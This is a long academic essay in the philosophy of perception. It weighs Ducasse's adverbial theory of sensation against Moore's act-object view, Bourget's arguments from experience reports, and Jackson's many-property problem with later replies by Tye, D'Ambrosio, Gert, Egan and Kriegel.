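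This is a good reply to anyone whose only reason for believing in sense-data is that the question "What do you see?" always has an answer. But Anscombe's comparison is limited. There is no book in her example because the sentence is made up, but if it were true, there would have to be a book. Reports of hallucinations are often true, and we can ask what makes them true even if we should not ask what kind of thing an intentional object is. The answer might be a relation to something abstract or a feature of the person's own state. Bourget and Mendelovici mention that Anscombe can be read as holding that content is a feature of the state, but her remarks about grammar do not commit her to either answer.

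### "I ordered a red ball"

Bourget thinks the way we report experiences supports the view that consciousness is a relation. He starts with an ambiguity, which he illustrates with the sentence "I ordered a red ball".

Suppose a customer points to a particular ball in a shop window and orders it. She has ordered a red ball in the *de re* sense (Latin for "about the thing"), since there is a red ball that she ordered. Now suppose that she fills in a form for one red ball, and the factory has not made any yet. She has still ordered a red ball, but only in the *de dicto* sense ("about what is said"), since there is no ball of which we could say that she ordered it. "I am experiencing a red ball" has both readings too. Bourget writes them in this way:

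- *De re*: ∃x (RedBall(x) ∧ Experiencing(I, x)). There is something that is a red ball and that I am experiencing.
- *De dicto*: Experiencing(I, ARedBall). Here "ARedBall" names something, but not a ball.

He argues that the *de dicto* reading, not the *de re* one, expresses what we notice when we attend to an experience. We can consistently suppose that the experience would be just as it is if there were no ball. The *de re* reading also leaves out how things look. Bourget (2017), in *Implications of Intensional Perceptual Ascriptions for Relationalism, Disjunctivism, and Representationalism*, imagines someone searching at night for pink-painted elephants that have escaped from a circus. The searcher wears infrared goggles that make everything look green. On spotting an elephant, the searcher can truthfully say "I see a pink elephant", though nothing looks pink. Someone who has taken a drug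 and says "I see a pink elephant" is telling us how things look, and there need not be an elephant.

The *de dicto* reading may seem to leave nothing for the experience to be a relation to, but Bourget denies this. When someone hallucinates a red ball, it is still true that there is something they experience, and it would be wrong to say that they experience nothing. Reports like this also support inferences. Suppose that a device connects two people's brains:

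1. You experience everything that I experience.
2. I am experiencing a red ball.
3. Therefore, you are experiencing a red ball.

We can tell that this inference is valid even if we do not know what a red ball is, so Bourget concludes that the form of the sentences makes it valid. "Experience" must have an *argument place*, a position that "a red ball" can fill and that "everything" can generalise over. Since there need not be a ball, he thinks something abstract fills this position. One candidate, from the logician Richard Montague, is the property of being a property that some red ball has.

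Bourget also argues that "see" means the same whether or not the thing seen is real. A person who has taken the drug can say "I saw the bed and a pink elephant". A sentence that uses one verb in two senses usually sounds like a joke, as in "She waved a flag and a farewell", but the sentence about the bed and the elephant does not. Since seeing a bed is a relation to the bed, he concludes that "saw" stands for a relation in the case of the elephant too.

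The same test gives some evidence against Ducasse, who said that "tasting" has two senses, because "I could taste quinine and a slight sweetness" sounds normal. But a word with a single meaning can cover two different relations. "Uncle" covers both a mother's brother and a father's brother, and someone with one of each can naturally say "I have two uncles." Ducasse allowed that awareness might be a single relation if we describe it generally enough.

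### What fills the argument place

Ducasse's own examples also pass Bourget's tests. If Ann danced a waltz, then there is something that Ann danced. If Ben danced everything that Ann danced, then Ben danced a waltz, and we can tell that this follows without knowing what a waltz is. Yet a waltz is not a separate thing that dancers come into contact with. Bourget could reply that dancing is a relation to an abstract kind of dance. But then what fills the argument place of "experience" might likewise be a kind of experience, and Ducasse could accept a relation to that. Bourget needs the argument place to be filled by something non-mental, such as the property of being red, and the inferences do not show that it is.

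We can also generalise about manners. If Ann sang badly, and Ben sang in every way that Ann sang, then Ben sang badly, but nobody would call badness an object of the singing. The word "something" also doesn't always introduce an existing thing. The Greeks worshipped something, namely Zeus. Anscombe remarks that what they worshipped was nothing, but it would be false to say that they worshipped nothing. So "There is something I experience" may mean only that the question "What do you experience?" has a true answer.

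Adverbialists have usually replied to arguments like Bourget's by rewording the report as something like "I experienced red-ball-ly". Bourget is right that this achieves nothing. We can turn any phrase into an adverb by adding hyphens and "-ly", so doing it here does not show that the original sentence is not about a relation. Similarly, a logician can represent "John eats" by the single letter P, but that does not show that the sentence has no subject. In the waltz example, we accept that there is an argument place and ask what fills it, so we don't need to reword anything.

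Bourget recognises that a report of an experience could have a relational form even if the experience did not. He suggests two ways to argue that the experience is relational too. If a proposition has the same structure as the sentence that expresses it, and a fact is a true proposition, then the fact that someone is experiencing a red ball is relational. One can reject this theory of facts, however. He also argues that all other verbs with this form express relations, so "experience" probably does as well. But a person can live a quiet life or sleep a deep sleep, and these are not relations to anything distinct from the living and the sleeping.

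### Would we talk this way anyway?

In a 2018 book, Mendelovici replied to an earlier version of the argument. According to Bourget, her reply was that people would describe their experiences in relational language even if experiences were not relations, because it is easier to reuse our words for balls and colours than to invent a second vocabulary for experiences.

This kind of reply is called *debunking*. Evidence supports a theory only if we would be more likely to have it if the theory were true than if the theory were false. If Mendelovici is right, we would talk the same way in either case. The dialogue by Bourget and Mendelovici makes a similar argument against the naive view. A fan who thinks about a pop singer may feel that the singer himself is part of the thought. But the fan would have had the same feeling if the singer had never existed, so the feeling is not evidence that the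 singer is part of the thought.

Bourget thinks ordinary language is better evidence than philosophers' introspection, because their theories may influence what they find. People were describing their experiences before anyone had a theory about the structure of consciousness. This is a fair point, but it does not answer Mendelovici, because people without theories would also find it convenient to reuse their words.

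Bourget has two more direct answers. One is that "red" and "ball" stand for properties of external things, and yet they describe the experience itself, not just what usually causes it. He thinks this is possible only if those properties are constituents of the experience. But when a patient complains of a stabbing pain, "stabbing" describes what the pain is like, and nobody thinks that stabbing is a constituent of the pain. Bourget could reply that "stabbing" is a metaphor and "red" is not. However, he also discusses people who "see stars" after getting up too quickly, and he says that "stars" here stands for things that look like stars, not for celestial bodies. This shows that words can lose their usual meaning in these reports and still describe what an experience is like. Mendelovici needs more than that, though, because a speck of light is no more a feature of the mind than a star is.

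He also answers that Mendelovici assumes people already have words for external things. He doubts they could have such words if the contents of their minds were only features of their own mental states. This objection would undermine her explanation, but it depends on a separate argument that the aspect view cannot explain how our thoughts can be true of the world. If that argument succeeds, it refutes the aspect view directly, and the evidence from language adds little.

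### What grammar settles

Bourget concedes that reflecting on usage cannot show that there are external objects that we experience. It also cannot show that we are related to abstract things, because we can learn from usage what our reports mean, but not whether they are true. Even if "I am experiencing a red ball" means that I am related to something, there may be no such relation, in which case the report is not strictly true. It could still be useful, just as we can tell people that it is getting dark by saying that the sun is going down, although the sun is not moving downwards.

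We therefore cannot tell from grammar whether a sensation of blue is a relation. Moore cannot infer from the word "of" that blue is distinct from the sensing of it, because we also speak of the dancing of a waltz, and the waltz is not distinct from the dancing. But anyone who denies the relation has to explain why it is true that a person hallucinating a red ball is experiencing something, and why we can reason about what people experience as though it were a thing two people could share.

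## Sensing blue as a determinate way of sensing

If blue is not an object of sensing, Ducasse needs another explanation of how the sensations of blue and green can be alike and yet differ. He can look to colours themselves for one, since blue is not colour plus something else.

### Determinables and determinates

In *Logic, Part I* (1921), W. E. Johnson called colour a *determinable* and red, blue and green its *determinates*. To be blue is to be coloured in a specific way. The terms are relative, since blue is a determinate of colour but is also a determinable, with navy as one of its determinates.

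Anything blue must be coloured, but something can be coloured without being blue. This is not enough to define how blue relates to colour, because the same is true of being red and square and being red. "Red and square" adds to red a second property that has nothing to do with colour, while blue adds no such property to colour.

The traditional definition of a species adds a second feature to a genus. Human beings are rational animals, where "animal" gives the genus and "rational" gives the *differentia*, the feature that separates humans from other animals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates*, Leibniz noticed that if a species is simply the two combined, we could as easily call "rational" the genus and define humans as the animal kind of rational being. We cannot do this with blue, because there is no second feature to swap with colour.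 As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinates vs. Determinables* remarks, on our ordinary understanding of colour only redness itself seems to separate red from the other colours.

Determinates differ from each other along dimensions that belong to their determinable. Colours vary in hue, brightness and saturation. Johnson observed that these vary more or less independently, but none can occur without the others. We can also compare the differences between colours. Red differs more from yellow than from orange, and orange lies between red and yellow. Red and circular are also different, but it makes no sense to ask how far apart they are.

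Determinates at the same level also exclude each other. A surface that is red all over is not also blue, and a flag that is red and blue has the two colours in different parts. This rule may have exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports David Armstrong's example of a sauce that is sweet and sour at once.

Johnson denied that red, yellow and green share some further quality. He thought we group them together because of the special way they differ from each other. Arthur Prior objected in 1949 that they do have something in common, since each characterises a thing in respect of its colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Determinables and Determinates* suggest that Johnson assumed that sharing a determinable would be like sharing a part. Moore made the same assumption about sensations when he called what they have in common an "element". But if Prior is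 right, blue and green can have something in common that is not a part of either.

### Blue as a kind of sensing

Ducasse held that "blue", "bitter" and "sweet" are names "not of objects of experience" but "of species of experience itself". To sense blue is to sense *bluely*, just as to dance a waltz is to dance in the manner we call waltzing. He often called this a relation of genus and species, but when he discussed colours he adopted Johnson's terms, "determinable" and "determinate", and his reply to Moore works best in those terms.

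Ducasse agreed with Moore that introspection can distinguish the awareness from the blue, but he thought we do this in the way that we distinguish the dancing in a waltz. A waltz and a polka are both dances and yet they differ, and nobody concludes that a waltz consists of dancing plus an object. If someone briefly opens the door of a ballroom, a person in the corridor may notice that people are dancing without noticing which dance it is. The dancing they noticed was real, but it was not something in addition to the waltzing.

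This would also explain why Moore found the awareness elusive. If awareness is only what sensing blue has in common with other kinds of sensing, nobody will find it as a separate item beside the blue.

Ducasse also offered what he called "circumstantial evidence" that blue depends on awareness. We know that green and sweet can exist apart because some apples are green but not sweet, and others are sweet but not green. We also find awareness without blue whenever we sense something else. But we can never observe blue without awareness, because to observe it is to be aware of it. This isn't evidence for his view, because we would be equally unable to observe unsensed blue if the world were full of it.

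Ducasse also considered the objection that we never sense blue in general, only *a* blue, which seems to be an instance and not a kind. He answered that this confuses being specific with being an instance. Blue includes cerulean and Prussian blue, and each of these includes many shades. We have no names for completely specific shades, but he suggested calling one "Anna cerulean" and another "Bertha cerulean". Anna cerulean is still a kind, since it might occur many times, once or never. Similarly, however much detail we add to the description of a dance, we only describe a more specific kind of dance, and there is no instance until somebody dances it.

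So on Ducasse's theory we do not sense an instance of blue. Our sensing in that completely specific manner *is* the instance.

| | Colour | Dancing | Sensing, according to Ducasse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinable | Colour | Dancing | Sensing |
| More specific kind, still a determinable | Blue | Waltzing | Sensing blue |
| Completely specific kind | Anna cerulean | Waltzing in one exact manner | Sensing Anna cerulean |
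| Instance | The colour of this plate now | One couple's waltz last night | Someone's sensing of that shade at noon |

Moore's blue bead does not count against this theory, because for Ducasse "blue" names a kind of awareness rather than describing the awareness. He compared "a blue awareness" to "an iron metal", which is a mistake because iron is itself a kind of metal, though we can speak of an iron kettle. He thought "blue" means something different when applied to an object. When we call a piece of lapis lazuli blue, we mean that in daylight it causes anyone who looks at it to have the experience called "blue".

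### Whether the second element returns

A waltz is an imperfect example of a determinate. We could define it as a dance in triple time with certain steps, and triple time also occurs in songs that nobody dances to. This looks more like a genus with a differentia. If sensing blue is like that, it consists of sensing plus something else, and Moore will say that the something else is blue. That would restore his second element, and blue might exist without sensing, just as triple time can occur without dancing.

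Ducasse could reply that every dance has some rhythm, as every colour has some hue, so triple time only specifies the rhythm that any dance must have. That is true, but a rhythm can occur without any dancing, whereas a hue cannot occur without some degree of brightness. Ducasse's remarks about shades of blue therefore support his theory better than the dance example he began with.

Ducasse can resist Moore's conclusion that blue could exist unsensed without claiming that sensing blue is a determinate of sensing. He could say instead that the differentia cannot exist alone. For example, having four straight sides separates squares from triangles, but no closed flat figure can have four straight sides without being a polygon. Ducasse could accept that a sensation of blue has two elements and say that they are inseparable in the same way. But he would then have to say what must be added to sensing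 to get sensing blue, and the obvious candidate is having blue as its object. If sensing blue is a determinate of sensing, nothing has to be added, so he needs this claim to deny that blue is an object.

The determinate reading also does not rule out that sensing blue is a relation, because relations can have determinates too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives distance as an example. Being two miles from a church is a specific way of being some distance from it, and it is a relation to the church. Similarly, being aware of blue could be a specific way of being aware of a colour and still be a relation to blue. Both theories can therefore accommodate the likeness and the difference from which Moore argued.

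### What a sensing is aware of

To explain why sensing is an awareness and waltzing is not, Ducasse said that in sensing we know the sensing itself. In his words, the activity knows "its own determinate nature on the given occasion".

Ducasse agreed that being aware of blue is different from being aware that one is aware of blue, though it might seem to follow that they are the same. If I say I know Mary is eight, and someone asks whether I really know it, I consider whether my grounds are good enough to count as knowledge. I don't look for more evidence about her age. Similarly, "I am aware that I am aware of blue" expresses a judgement that the concept of awareness fits my state. One can sense blue without making this judgement. Ducasse said that when we sense, we are aware of an awareness only in the sense in which anyone who strikes strikes a stroke.

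This answers the objection but makes it harder to see how sensing could be knowledge of anything. A man who strikes a stroke need not know whether it was a jab or a hook. If we are aware of an awareness only in the sense in which he strikes a stroke, then an awareness occurs, but we need not know which kind it is. Ducasse needs the further claim that a person who senses, unlike one who strikes, thereby knows the character of what he is doing. That may well be true, since it is hard to think how else we could know what a pain is like, but the comparison with strokes and dances gives no reason to believe it.

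Colours that are hard to tell apart create a difficulty for this further claim. Evan Fales, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, describes a series of colours in which nobody can distinguish any member from the next, though everyone can distinguish members further apart. If each sensing revealed its exact nature, we might expect to notice the small differences too. Ducasse could reply that this knowledge is "intuitive" and not a judgement, as he says elsewhere, so a person may know two shades in this way and still be unable to judge that they differ. But then a person who knows the exact shade knows very little about it.

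Ducasse also tried to explain why vision seems to divide into an act and an object. C. D. Broad had written that a sensation of red seems obviously to involve an act of sensing and a red object, but that a headache does not so obviously involve an act and a "headachy" object. On Moore's theory, both should involve an act and an object. Ducasse suggested that Broad had noticed the feeling of the eye muscles, which aim and focus the eyes whenever we look at something. We have no comparable organ to aim when we have a headache. These feelings are distinct from the red, since blind people have them too, and Ducasse was sure that a person with numbed eye muscles would still see red.

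This plausibly explains why we seem to find an *act* in seeing, but it does not explain why the red seems to be an *object*, something in front of us with a shape and a position.

### Moore's coloured patches

Moore took up this point in his 1942 reply. He first objected to the phrase "I taste bitter", which in ordinary English would mean that anyone who bit the speaker would find him bitter, like quinine. We would naturally say "I've got a bitter taste in my mouth" instead. Moore thought this significant, presumably because it sounds like a report of something that is there and is bitter.

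Moore also thought that "bitter" is ambiguous in the same way as "blue". Quinine is bitter even when nobody is tasting it, but the taste in someone's mouth is bitter in another sense. Ducasse had explained the difference by saying that bitter is a property of quinine but a species of taste. Moore called it "absolute nonsense" to say that bitter is a species of the particular taste someone is tasting. Moore was right about that, but Ducasse had said that bitter is a species of taste in general. They really disagreed about whether there is a particular taste, distinct from the tasting, that has the quality of being bitter.

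Moore was by then inclined to accept Ducasse's conclusion that blue cannot exist unsensed, but he did not think Ducasse had proved it. He agreed that a "cut", a kind of stroke in cricket, cannot exist when nobody is making it. He asked why we should think that blue is related to seeing as a cut is related to hitting, and found no good reason in Ducasse's essay.

Moore then gave a reason to think that it is not. We cannot see the quality blue without seeing something that has it, such as a patch, speck, line or spot. A patch is neither a quality nor a kind of anything. He granted that the comparison with a cut had "a certain plausibility" for qualities, but thought it had none for the relation between a patch and the seeing of it.

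Ducasse need not accept that there is a patch. Moore said it was "evident" to him that whenever we see blue we see something blue, but this is close to the phenomenal principle, which Ducasse's theory rejects. If a woman with closed eyes senses bluely, a certain kind of sensing occurs, but it does not follow that a blue patch exists.

However, her experience involves more than a colour. In his reply to Paul Marhenke, another contributor to the same volume, Moore imagined seeing two round blue after-images with his eyes closed, the left one larger than the right. He thought we can compare their sizes without measuring them against anything else. If there are no patches, Ducasse must say that there are two sensings, or one more complicated sensing. He must also say which features of the sensing we describe as "round", "larger" and "on the left", because a sensing is not round and one sensing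 is not to the left of another. He wrote that the eyes give us "place and shape intuitions" as well as colours, but he never explained these as ways of sensing. Later adverbialists have tried to supply this explanation, including Uriah Kriegel, who makes further use of determinables.

The objection shows that Ducasse had a theory of only one feature of visual experience, though it does not refute him. It also weakens his appeal to Occam's razor, because the two relations he allowed do not account for the two after-images without a further explanation of shape and position. He preferred examples from taste, and because a bitter taste has hardly any shape, the problem was easy to overlook.

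Moore's own theory also had a gap, since he could not say why no after-image can exist unsensed. On Ducasse's theory, what we call an after-image is an episode of sensing, so it cannot exist unsensed, just as a waltz cannot take place without someone dancing it.

### Why blue is more like green than like sweet

Sensing blue is more like sensing green than like tasting something sweet. Moore can say that the sensations of blue and green resemble each other because their objects do. If blue and green are not objects, the ways of sensing must themselves resemble each other to different degrees.

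If sensing blue and sensing green are determinates of sensing, then tasting sweetness is one too, which raises a problem. Johnson thought that we cannot compare a colour with a note because colour and pitch do not fall under any higher determinable. If sensing were a determinable in his sense, we should be able to say how much sensing blue differs from hearing middle C. The two should also usually exclude each other, but people see and hear at the same time. So sensing colours may be a determinable, with sensing blue and sensing a particular shade below it, while sensing in general is not. Ducasse can still answer Moore's argument about blue and green, since sensing either is a way of sensing colour. It is less clear that he can say what all sensations have in common, which is what Moore meant by "consciousness".

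Exclusion causes some trouble even within the sensing of colours, because a person can sense two colours at once. Ducasse's own example was a man who sees a green apple and the pink of his nose together. A flag can be two colours because it has parts, so Ducasse needs either one sensing with parts or several sensings at once.

Wilfrid Sellars gave a more informative account of the resemblances in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). He imagined an ancestor, Jones, whose people do not yet have the concept of a sensation. Jones wants to explain what someone who sees a red triangle has in common with someone who only seems to see one. He proposes that both have an *impression*, a state that objects normally produce in us by acting on the senses, and he models this state on a red, triangular wafer inside the perceiver.

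Jones models the impression on a wafer, not on someone *seeing* a wafer, which would bring back an act and an object. He does not take the model literally. The impression is a state of the person, not a thing, and it is neither red nor triangular. He keeps only a pattern from the model. According to Sellars, the resemblances and differences among visual impressions have the same structure as those among the colours and shapes of visible objects. Orange lies between red and yellow, so the impression of orange lies between the impressions of red and of yellow.

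*Demystifying the myth of sensation* (Corti 2022) describes how Sellars developed this view in later work, where he too compared sensing red to waltzing. On his account, states of sensing have characteristics that are not colours but are enough like colours to guide us in judging that something is red. Sellars answered doubts that a state could be like a colour by asking, "is it absurd to speak of analogies between a dance and a statue?" Unlike Ducasse, he thought that sensations cause our judgements without being knowledge of anything, and that we are not aware of them as sensations. He therefore did not need to explain how a sensing could be knowledge of its own nature.

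Because Sellars included shapes in the system, he could say more than Ducasse about Moore's patches. The impressions of a round patch and a square one differ in a way that corresponds to the difference between round and square. But he described the resemblances among impressions without explaining why they hold. This is not a serious fault, because nobody can explain why blue itself is more like green than like sweet. Prior thought that all we can say about how red differs from blue is that they differ in colour, or that one is red and the other blue.

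Moore's theory still has one advantage, which is that it needs only one set of resemblances, those among the colours, and sensations resemble each other because of these. Sellars has two sets, one among the colours of things and another among our states, so he has to explain why they match. He can say that coloured things cause the states, but similar causes do not always have similar effects. For example, a slight turn of a radio dial can bring in a very different programme.

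Ducasse's explanation is simpler: for lapis lazuli to be blue is for it to cause people to sense blue in daylight. If so, the colours of things resemble each other only because the sensings they cause do, and there is again only one set of resemblances. But this makes the colour of a stone only a power to affect us. Sellars thought that we understand the redness of physical things first and understand impressions by analogy with it. He may be right about the order in which we learn the concepts, but that order is compatible with Ducasse's view. A child could learn to call stones blue before knowing anything about sensations, even if being blue were only a power to cause them.

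## Experiences of several things at once: the many-property problem

Moore's example of two after-images, one larger than the other, showed that Ducasse had no account of how someone senses two things together. Frank Jackson later used cases of this kind to build a general objection to adverbialism, known as the *many-property problem*. He published it in *On the Adverbial Analysis of Visual Experience* (1975) and restated it in a 1977 book. The objection is probably the main reason few philosophers now defend adverbialism about perception.

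Suppose that Mary is hallucinating, and that she has one of these two experiences:

- Experience A: a red square beside a green triangle.
- Experience B: a green square beside a red triangle.

Both experiences involve the same two colours and the same two shapes. They differ only in which colour goes with which shape, and Mary could tell them apart at a glance.

### Jackson's dilemma

Believers in sense-data can easily describe the difference. They say that in experience A there are two things, x and y, that Mary senses:

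∃x∃y(Red(x) ∧ Square(x) ∧ Green(y) ∧ Triangular(y) ∧ Beside(x, y) ∧ Senses(Mary, x) ∧ Senses(Mary, y))

Here "red" and "square" apply to the same thing, x. In experience B, "green" and "square" do.

Adverbialists deny that there are any such things. If to sense blue is to sense bluely, then in experience A Mary presumably senses redly, squarely, greenly and triangularly. We can write this as a description of a single event of sensing, e:

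∃e(Sensing(e) ∧ Subject(e, Mary) ∧ Redly(e) ∧ Squarely(e) ∧ Greenly(e) ∧ Triangularly(e))

In experience B she senses greenly, squarely, redly and triangularly. But the order in which we join statements with "and" makes no difference to what they say, so this is the same description. (It also leaves out "beside", which causes trouble later.)

An obvious repair is to fuse the adverbs. In experience A Mary senses red-squarely and green-triangularly, and in experience B she senses green-squarely and red-triangularly. These descriptions differ, but we can no longer infer from "Mary senses red-squarely" that she senses redly. We should be able to, since anyone who senses a red square senses something red. But if "red-squarely" is a single word for a single way of sensing, "red" is no more a part of its meaning than "ham" is part of the meaning of "hamster".

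So the adverbialist either gives two different experiences the same description or loses a plainly valid inference. D'Ambrosio, in *The Many-Property Problem is Your Problem, Too* (2021), calls these the expressive problem and the inferential problem. Either problem is easy to solve on its own.

Perhaps Mary has two sensings at once, and senses redly and squarely in one and greenly and triangularly in the other. D'Ambrosio, in *A New Perceptual Adverbialism* (2019), compares her case to that of John, who makes one horrible, unforgivable error and one harmless, forgivable error. If we say only that John erred horribly, unforgivably, harmlessly and forgivably, we have not said which features go together. D'Ambrosio uses the example to illustrate the problem, but it also suggests a solution, because John erred twice and we can describe each error separately.

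If the adverbialist says that Mary has two sensings, they can distinguish experience A from experience B and still infer that she senses redly. But both sensings occur in Mary at the same time, and the obvious way to count them is to count the shapes she seems to see. The sensings are also not beside each other, so the adverbialist needs some other relation between them that corresponds to one shape appearing beside the other. Each sensing would then have something like a colour, a shape and a position of its own, and would begin to resemble a sense-datum.

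### Tye's operators

Michael Tye defended adverbialism for years before he abandoned it for a representational theory. In 1975 he suggested rewriting "I have a sensation of a red square" as "I have an of-a-red-square sensation", and then as "I sense a-red-square-ly". The hyphens keep "red" and "square" together, but the result is another fused adverb, and we have no grounds for dropping "red" or "square" from it.

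In *The Metaphysics of Mind* (1989) Tye used a richer logic, in which adverbs are *operators on predicates*. An operator of this kind turns a predicate into a more specific one, as "slowly" turns "walks" into "walks slowly". Since anyone who walks slowly walks, the logic has a rule that lets us drop the adverb. For colours and shapes, Tye needs a further operator that joins two ways of sensing into one in which they coincide. If we write it as "+", then in experience A Mary senses in this way:

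(redly + squarely) beside (greenly + triangularly)

In experience B, Mary senses (greenly + squarely) beside (redly + triangularly). The brackets keep the two descriptions apart. Unlike a hyphen, "+" leaves "redly" as a separate part of the description, so a rule can let us infer that she senses redly.

Alexander Dinges argued in 2015 that this solution fails when one thing stands in several relations, which he called the *many-relations problem*. Suppose Mary's red square is beside a green triangle and above a blue circle. With Tye's operators, we can say that she senses (redly + squarely) beside (greenly + triangularly), and that she senses (redly + squarely) above (bluely + circularly). But both statements would also be true if she were hallucinating two red squares, one beside the triangle and the other above the circle. The sense-datum theorist's formula makes clear that it is the same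 square by using the letter x for it in both relations.

Tye could introduce a new operator for this arrangement of three things. He would then need another for each arrangement of four, and so on, each with its own rules of inference.

### Whole phrases as adverbs

D'Ambrosio keeps the letters x and y but puts them in a different place. He starts from verbs such as "seek". John can seek a dragon although there are none, and he can seek a business partner without seeking anyone in particular. Following Nelson Goodman and Graeme Forbes, D'Ambrosio says that "a dragon" classifies John's search, as "three-storey" classifies a building, rather than naming an object of the search. John is engaged in a dragon-search, which succeeds only if he finds a dragon.

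D'Ambrosio treats sensing in the same way, with seeing in place of finding. Mary's sensing succeeds only if she sees something that fits, where seeing is a relation to a real thing. In the 2021 paper he explains how the meaning of a report results from the meanings of its words. If we report experience A as an experience of "a red square and a green triangle beside it", his method applies as follows.

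1. The phrase "a red square and a green triangle beside it" stands for a *generalised quantifier*, which is a collection of properties. Call it Q. It contains every property P that some red square and some green triangle beside it both have: λP∃x∃y[Red(x) ∧ Square(x) ∧ Green(y) ∧ Triangular(y) ∧ Beside(x, y) ∧ P(x) ∧ P(y)].
2. The ending "-ly" turns Q into a modifier, which takes a verb and makes a more specific verb from it. English does something similar when it turns "fish" into "salmon-fish".
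3. Applying the modifier to "sense" gives the verb "Q-sense".
4. Adding the subject gives "Mary Q-senses". This verb has a subject and no object, like "Mary sleeps".

He then adds a rule for Q-sensing. Mary Q-senses if and only if she is the subject of a sensing and, in every possible situation where that sensing succeeds, the property of being seen by Mary belongs to Q. That is, her sensing succeeds only if she sees a red square and a green triangle beside it.

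Experience B involves a different quantifier, since "green" and "square" apply to x in it. The rule also gives the missing inference. Mary's sensing in experience A succeeds only if she sees a red square and a green triangle beside it, and therefore only if she sees something red. According to the rule, having that success condition is what it is to sense something red. Dinges's case needs only a third letter for the blue circle, because x can occur in as many relations as we like.

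This solves both of Jackson's problems without supposing that any shapes exist when Mary hallucinates, because the letters x and y stand for things she would see if her sensing succeeded. However, D'Ambrosio has to treat seeing, a relation to real things, as more basic than sensing. This reverses the order of explanation in Ducasse, who explained tasting quinine partly in terms of tasting bitter. D'Ambrosio's theory would therefore not suit an adverbialist who hoped to explain our contact with real things in terms of ways of sensing.

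D'Ambrosio also ran three studies to test whether English verbs of perception behave like "search" or like "touch", since people can search for something that does not exist but cannot touch it. "Perceives" behaved much like "search", and "senses" did so in two of the three respects he tested. "Sees" behaved mostly like "touch". This is some evidence that he did not simply invent the reading he needs, but it does not favour adverbialism over its rivals, because other theories of verbs like "seek" give them an abstract object, and Bourget applies one of these theories to reports of experience.

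### Aspirin and acetylsalicylic acid

D'Ambrosio's rule permits more inferences than it should. Joshua Gert, another adverbialist, gives the example of a small child who hallucinates a bottle of aspirin. Aspirin is acetylsalicylic acid, so in every situation where the child sees a bottle of aspirin, the child sees a bottle of acetylsalicylic acid. The rule therefore implies that the child is hallucinating a bottle of acetylsalicylic acid, which Gert thinks does not follow.

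The example is not ideal. A bottle of aspirin can look just like a bottle of other white tablets, so one may doubt that the child's experience is strictly of aspirin either. Mary's triangle avoids this doubt, since she certainly senses something triangular. The angles of a triangle on a flat surface add up to 180 degrees, so by D'Ambrosio's rule, Mary senses a figure whose angles add up to 180 degrees, even if she has never heard of degrees. D'Ambrosio accepts that his rule has such consequences. It even implies that anyone who senses anything senses something identical to itself. He points out that a standard theory of belief has the same defect, and that there are known ways to repair it.

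Gert agrees that adverbialists should describe ways of perceiving in terms of objects as well as properties, but he relies on the notion of information rather than D'Ambrosio's notion of success. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age without representing it. In the same way, a person's experience can carry information about what is in front of them. We can use this information to pick out a way of experiencing, even if the experience, like the vibrating of a string, is not a relation.

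To illustrate, Gert uses an account on which the information a signal carries depends on how probable it makes each of several possibilities, given some background knowledge. Suppose there was a 1 per cent chance that Mary would have a red square beside a green triangle in front of her, and the same chance that she would have a green square beside a red triangle. If we learn that she is experiencing in the way she does in experience A, the first chance might rise to 90 per cent and the second fall almost to zero. The two ways of experiencing therefore carry different information. Because information depends on background knowledge, a signal can also carry information about aspirin without carrying information about acetylsalicylic acid, if we don't know that they are the same.

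Whether Gert can keep the inference from a red square to something red depends on how we measure information. Something red is always at least as probable as a red square, but a signal can raise the probability of a red square while lowering the probability of something red. For example, a signal might change the chance of a red square from 10 to 60 per cent, of a red circle from 80 to 0, and of a blue circle from 10 to 40. The chance of something red then falls from 90 to 60 per cent. So to keep the inference, Gert should measure information by the resulting probability rather than by the increase.

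The dependence on background knowledge is a harder problem. To a chemist, the child's experience carries information about acetylsalicylic acid. The chemist can learn more from it than other people can, but that does not change what the experience is like. Gert could respond by counting only what the child knows, but a baby who knows almost nothing can also have an experience of a red square.

Egan, in *The Structure of Perceptual Experience*, also describes experiences in terms of the external world, but without probabilities. She develops Sellars's idea that we sort our sensations by the things that normally cause them. In experience A, Mary has the type of experience a normal person would have when facing a red square beside a green triangle, in good light and with open eyes. In the world, the red already belongs to the square, so Egan says the properties come bound together "for free".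 She also keeps the inference, because anyone who faces a red square faces something red.

But anyone who faces a red square made of wood also faces something that will burn, and it does not follow that they have an experience of something that will burn. Egan can answer that we use only some features of the world, such as colours and shapes, to sort our experiences. That seems right, but then the inference to something red depends on colour being one of those features, as well as on what the person is facing.

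### Green dragons and dragons

The many-property problem also arises for thought. Thinking of a green dragon and a red knight differs from thinking of a red dragon and a green knight, and an adverbialist who simply lists the adverbs can't describe the difference.

Kriegel accepts fused adverbs here. To recover the inference from thinking of a green dragon to thinking of a dragon, he says that the first is a determinate of the second, as being blue is a determinate of being coloured. He observes that if Jill ate a raspberry, she ate a berry. This follows from what raspberries are, not from the word "raspberry" ending in "berry", and it would be true whatever raspberries were called. Similarly, Kriegel thinks, anyone who thinks of a green dragon thinks of a dragon because of what these ways of thinking are, however we describe them.

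In *The Determinable-Determinate Relation Can't Save Adverbialism* (2018), Grzankowski objects to Kriegel's appeal to determinables. A blue stone must also be some more specific shade, such as turquoise. So if thinking of a dragon is a determinable, anyone who thinks of a dragon must also think of a more specific sort of dragon, such as a green or sleeping one. Yet a child who hears that the next story has a dragon in it may think of a dragon and nothing more. Grzankowski imagines someone whose only concepts are of redness and of an object called Tony. This person could think that Tony is red, but nothing more specific, such as that Tony is a red square.

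Kriegel might reply that a thought that leaves the dragon's colour open is itself a specific kind of thought, alongside thoughts of green dragons and red ones. But he would then have to explain what it is to think in a way that leaves a colour open, without appealing to a relation to a dragon or to a description of one.

Grzankowski's objection is weaker for perception, which was not Kriegel's main concern. Mary can't have a visual experience of a red square without sensing some specific shade of red, so the demand for something more specific seems reasonable. Grzankowski replies that a person in a pitch-dark room sees blackness without seeing any shape. But this blackness might still be specific in other ways, such as in how deep it is or in seeming to be on every side. *The Many Property Problem*, a chapter of a book that defends an adverbial theory of visual experience, replies to Jackson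 by proposing that each visual experience occurs in many ways at once, some of which are determinates of others.

A different difficulty applies to both perception and thought. Experience A seems to be an experience of a red square plus something unconnected with it, a green triangle, whereas blue is not colour plus a second property. So Kriegel cannot use our understanding of colours to explain how experience A is a determinate of sensing a red square, and he seems to have named the entailment without explaining why it holds.

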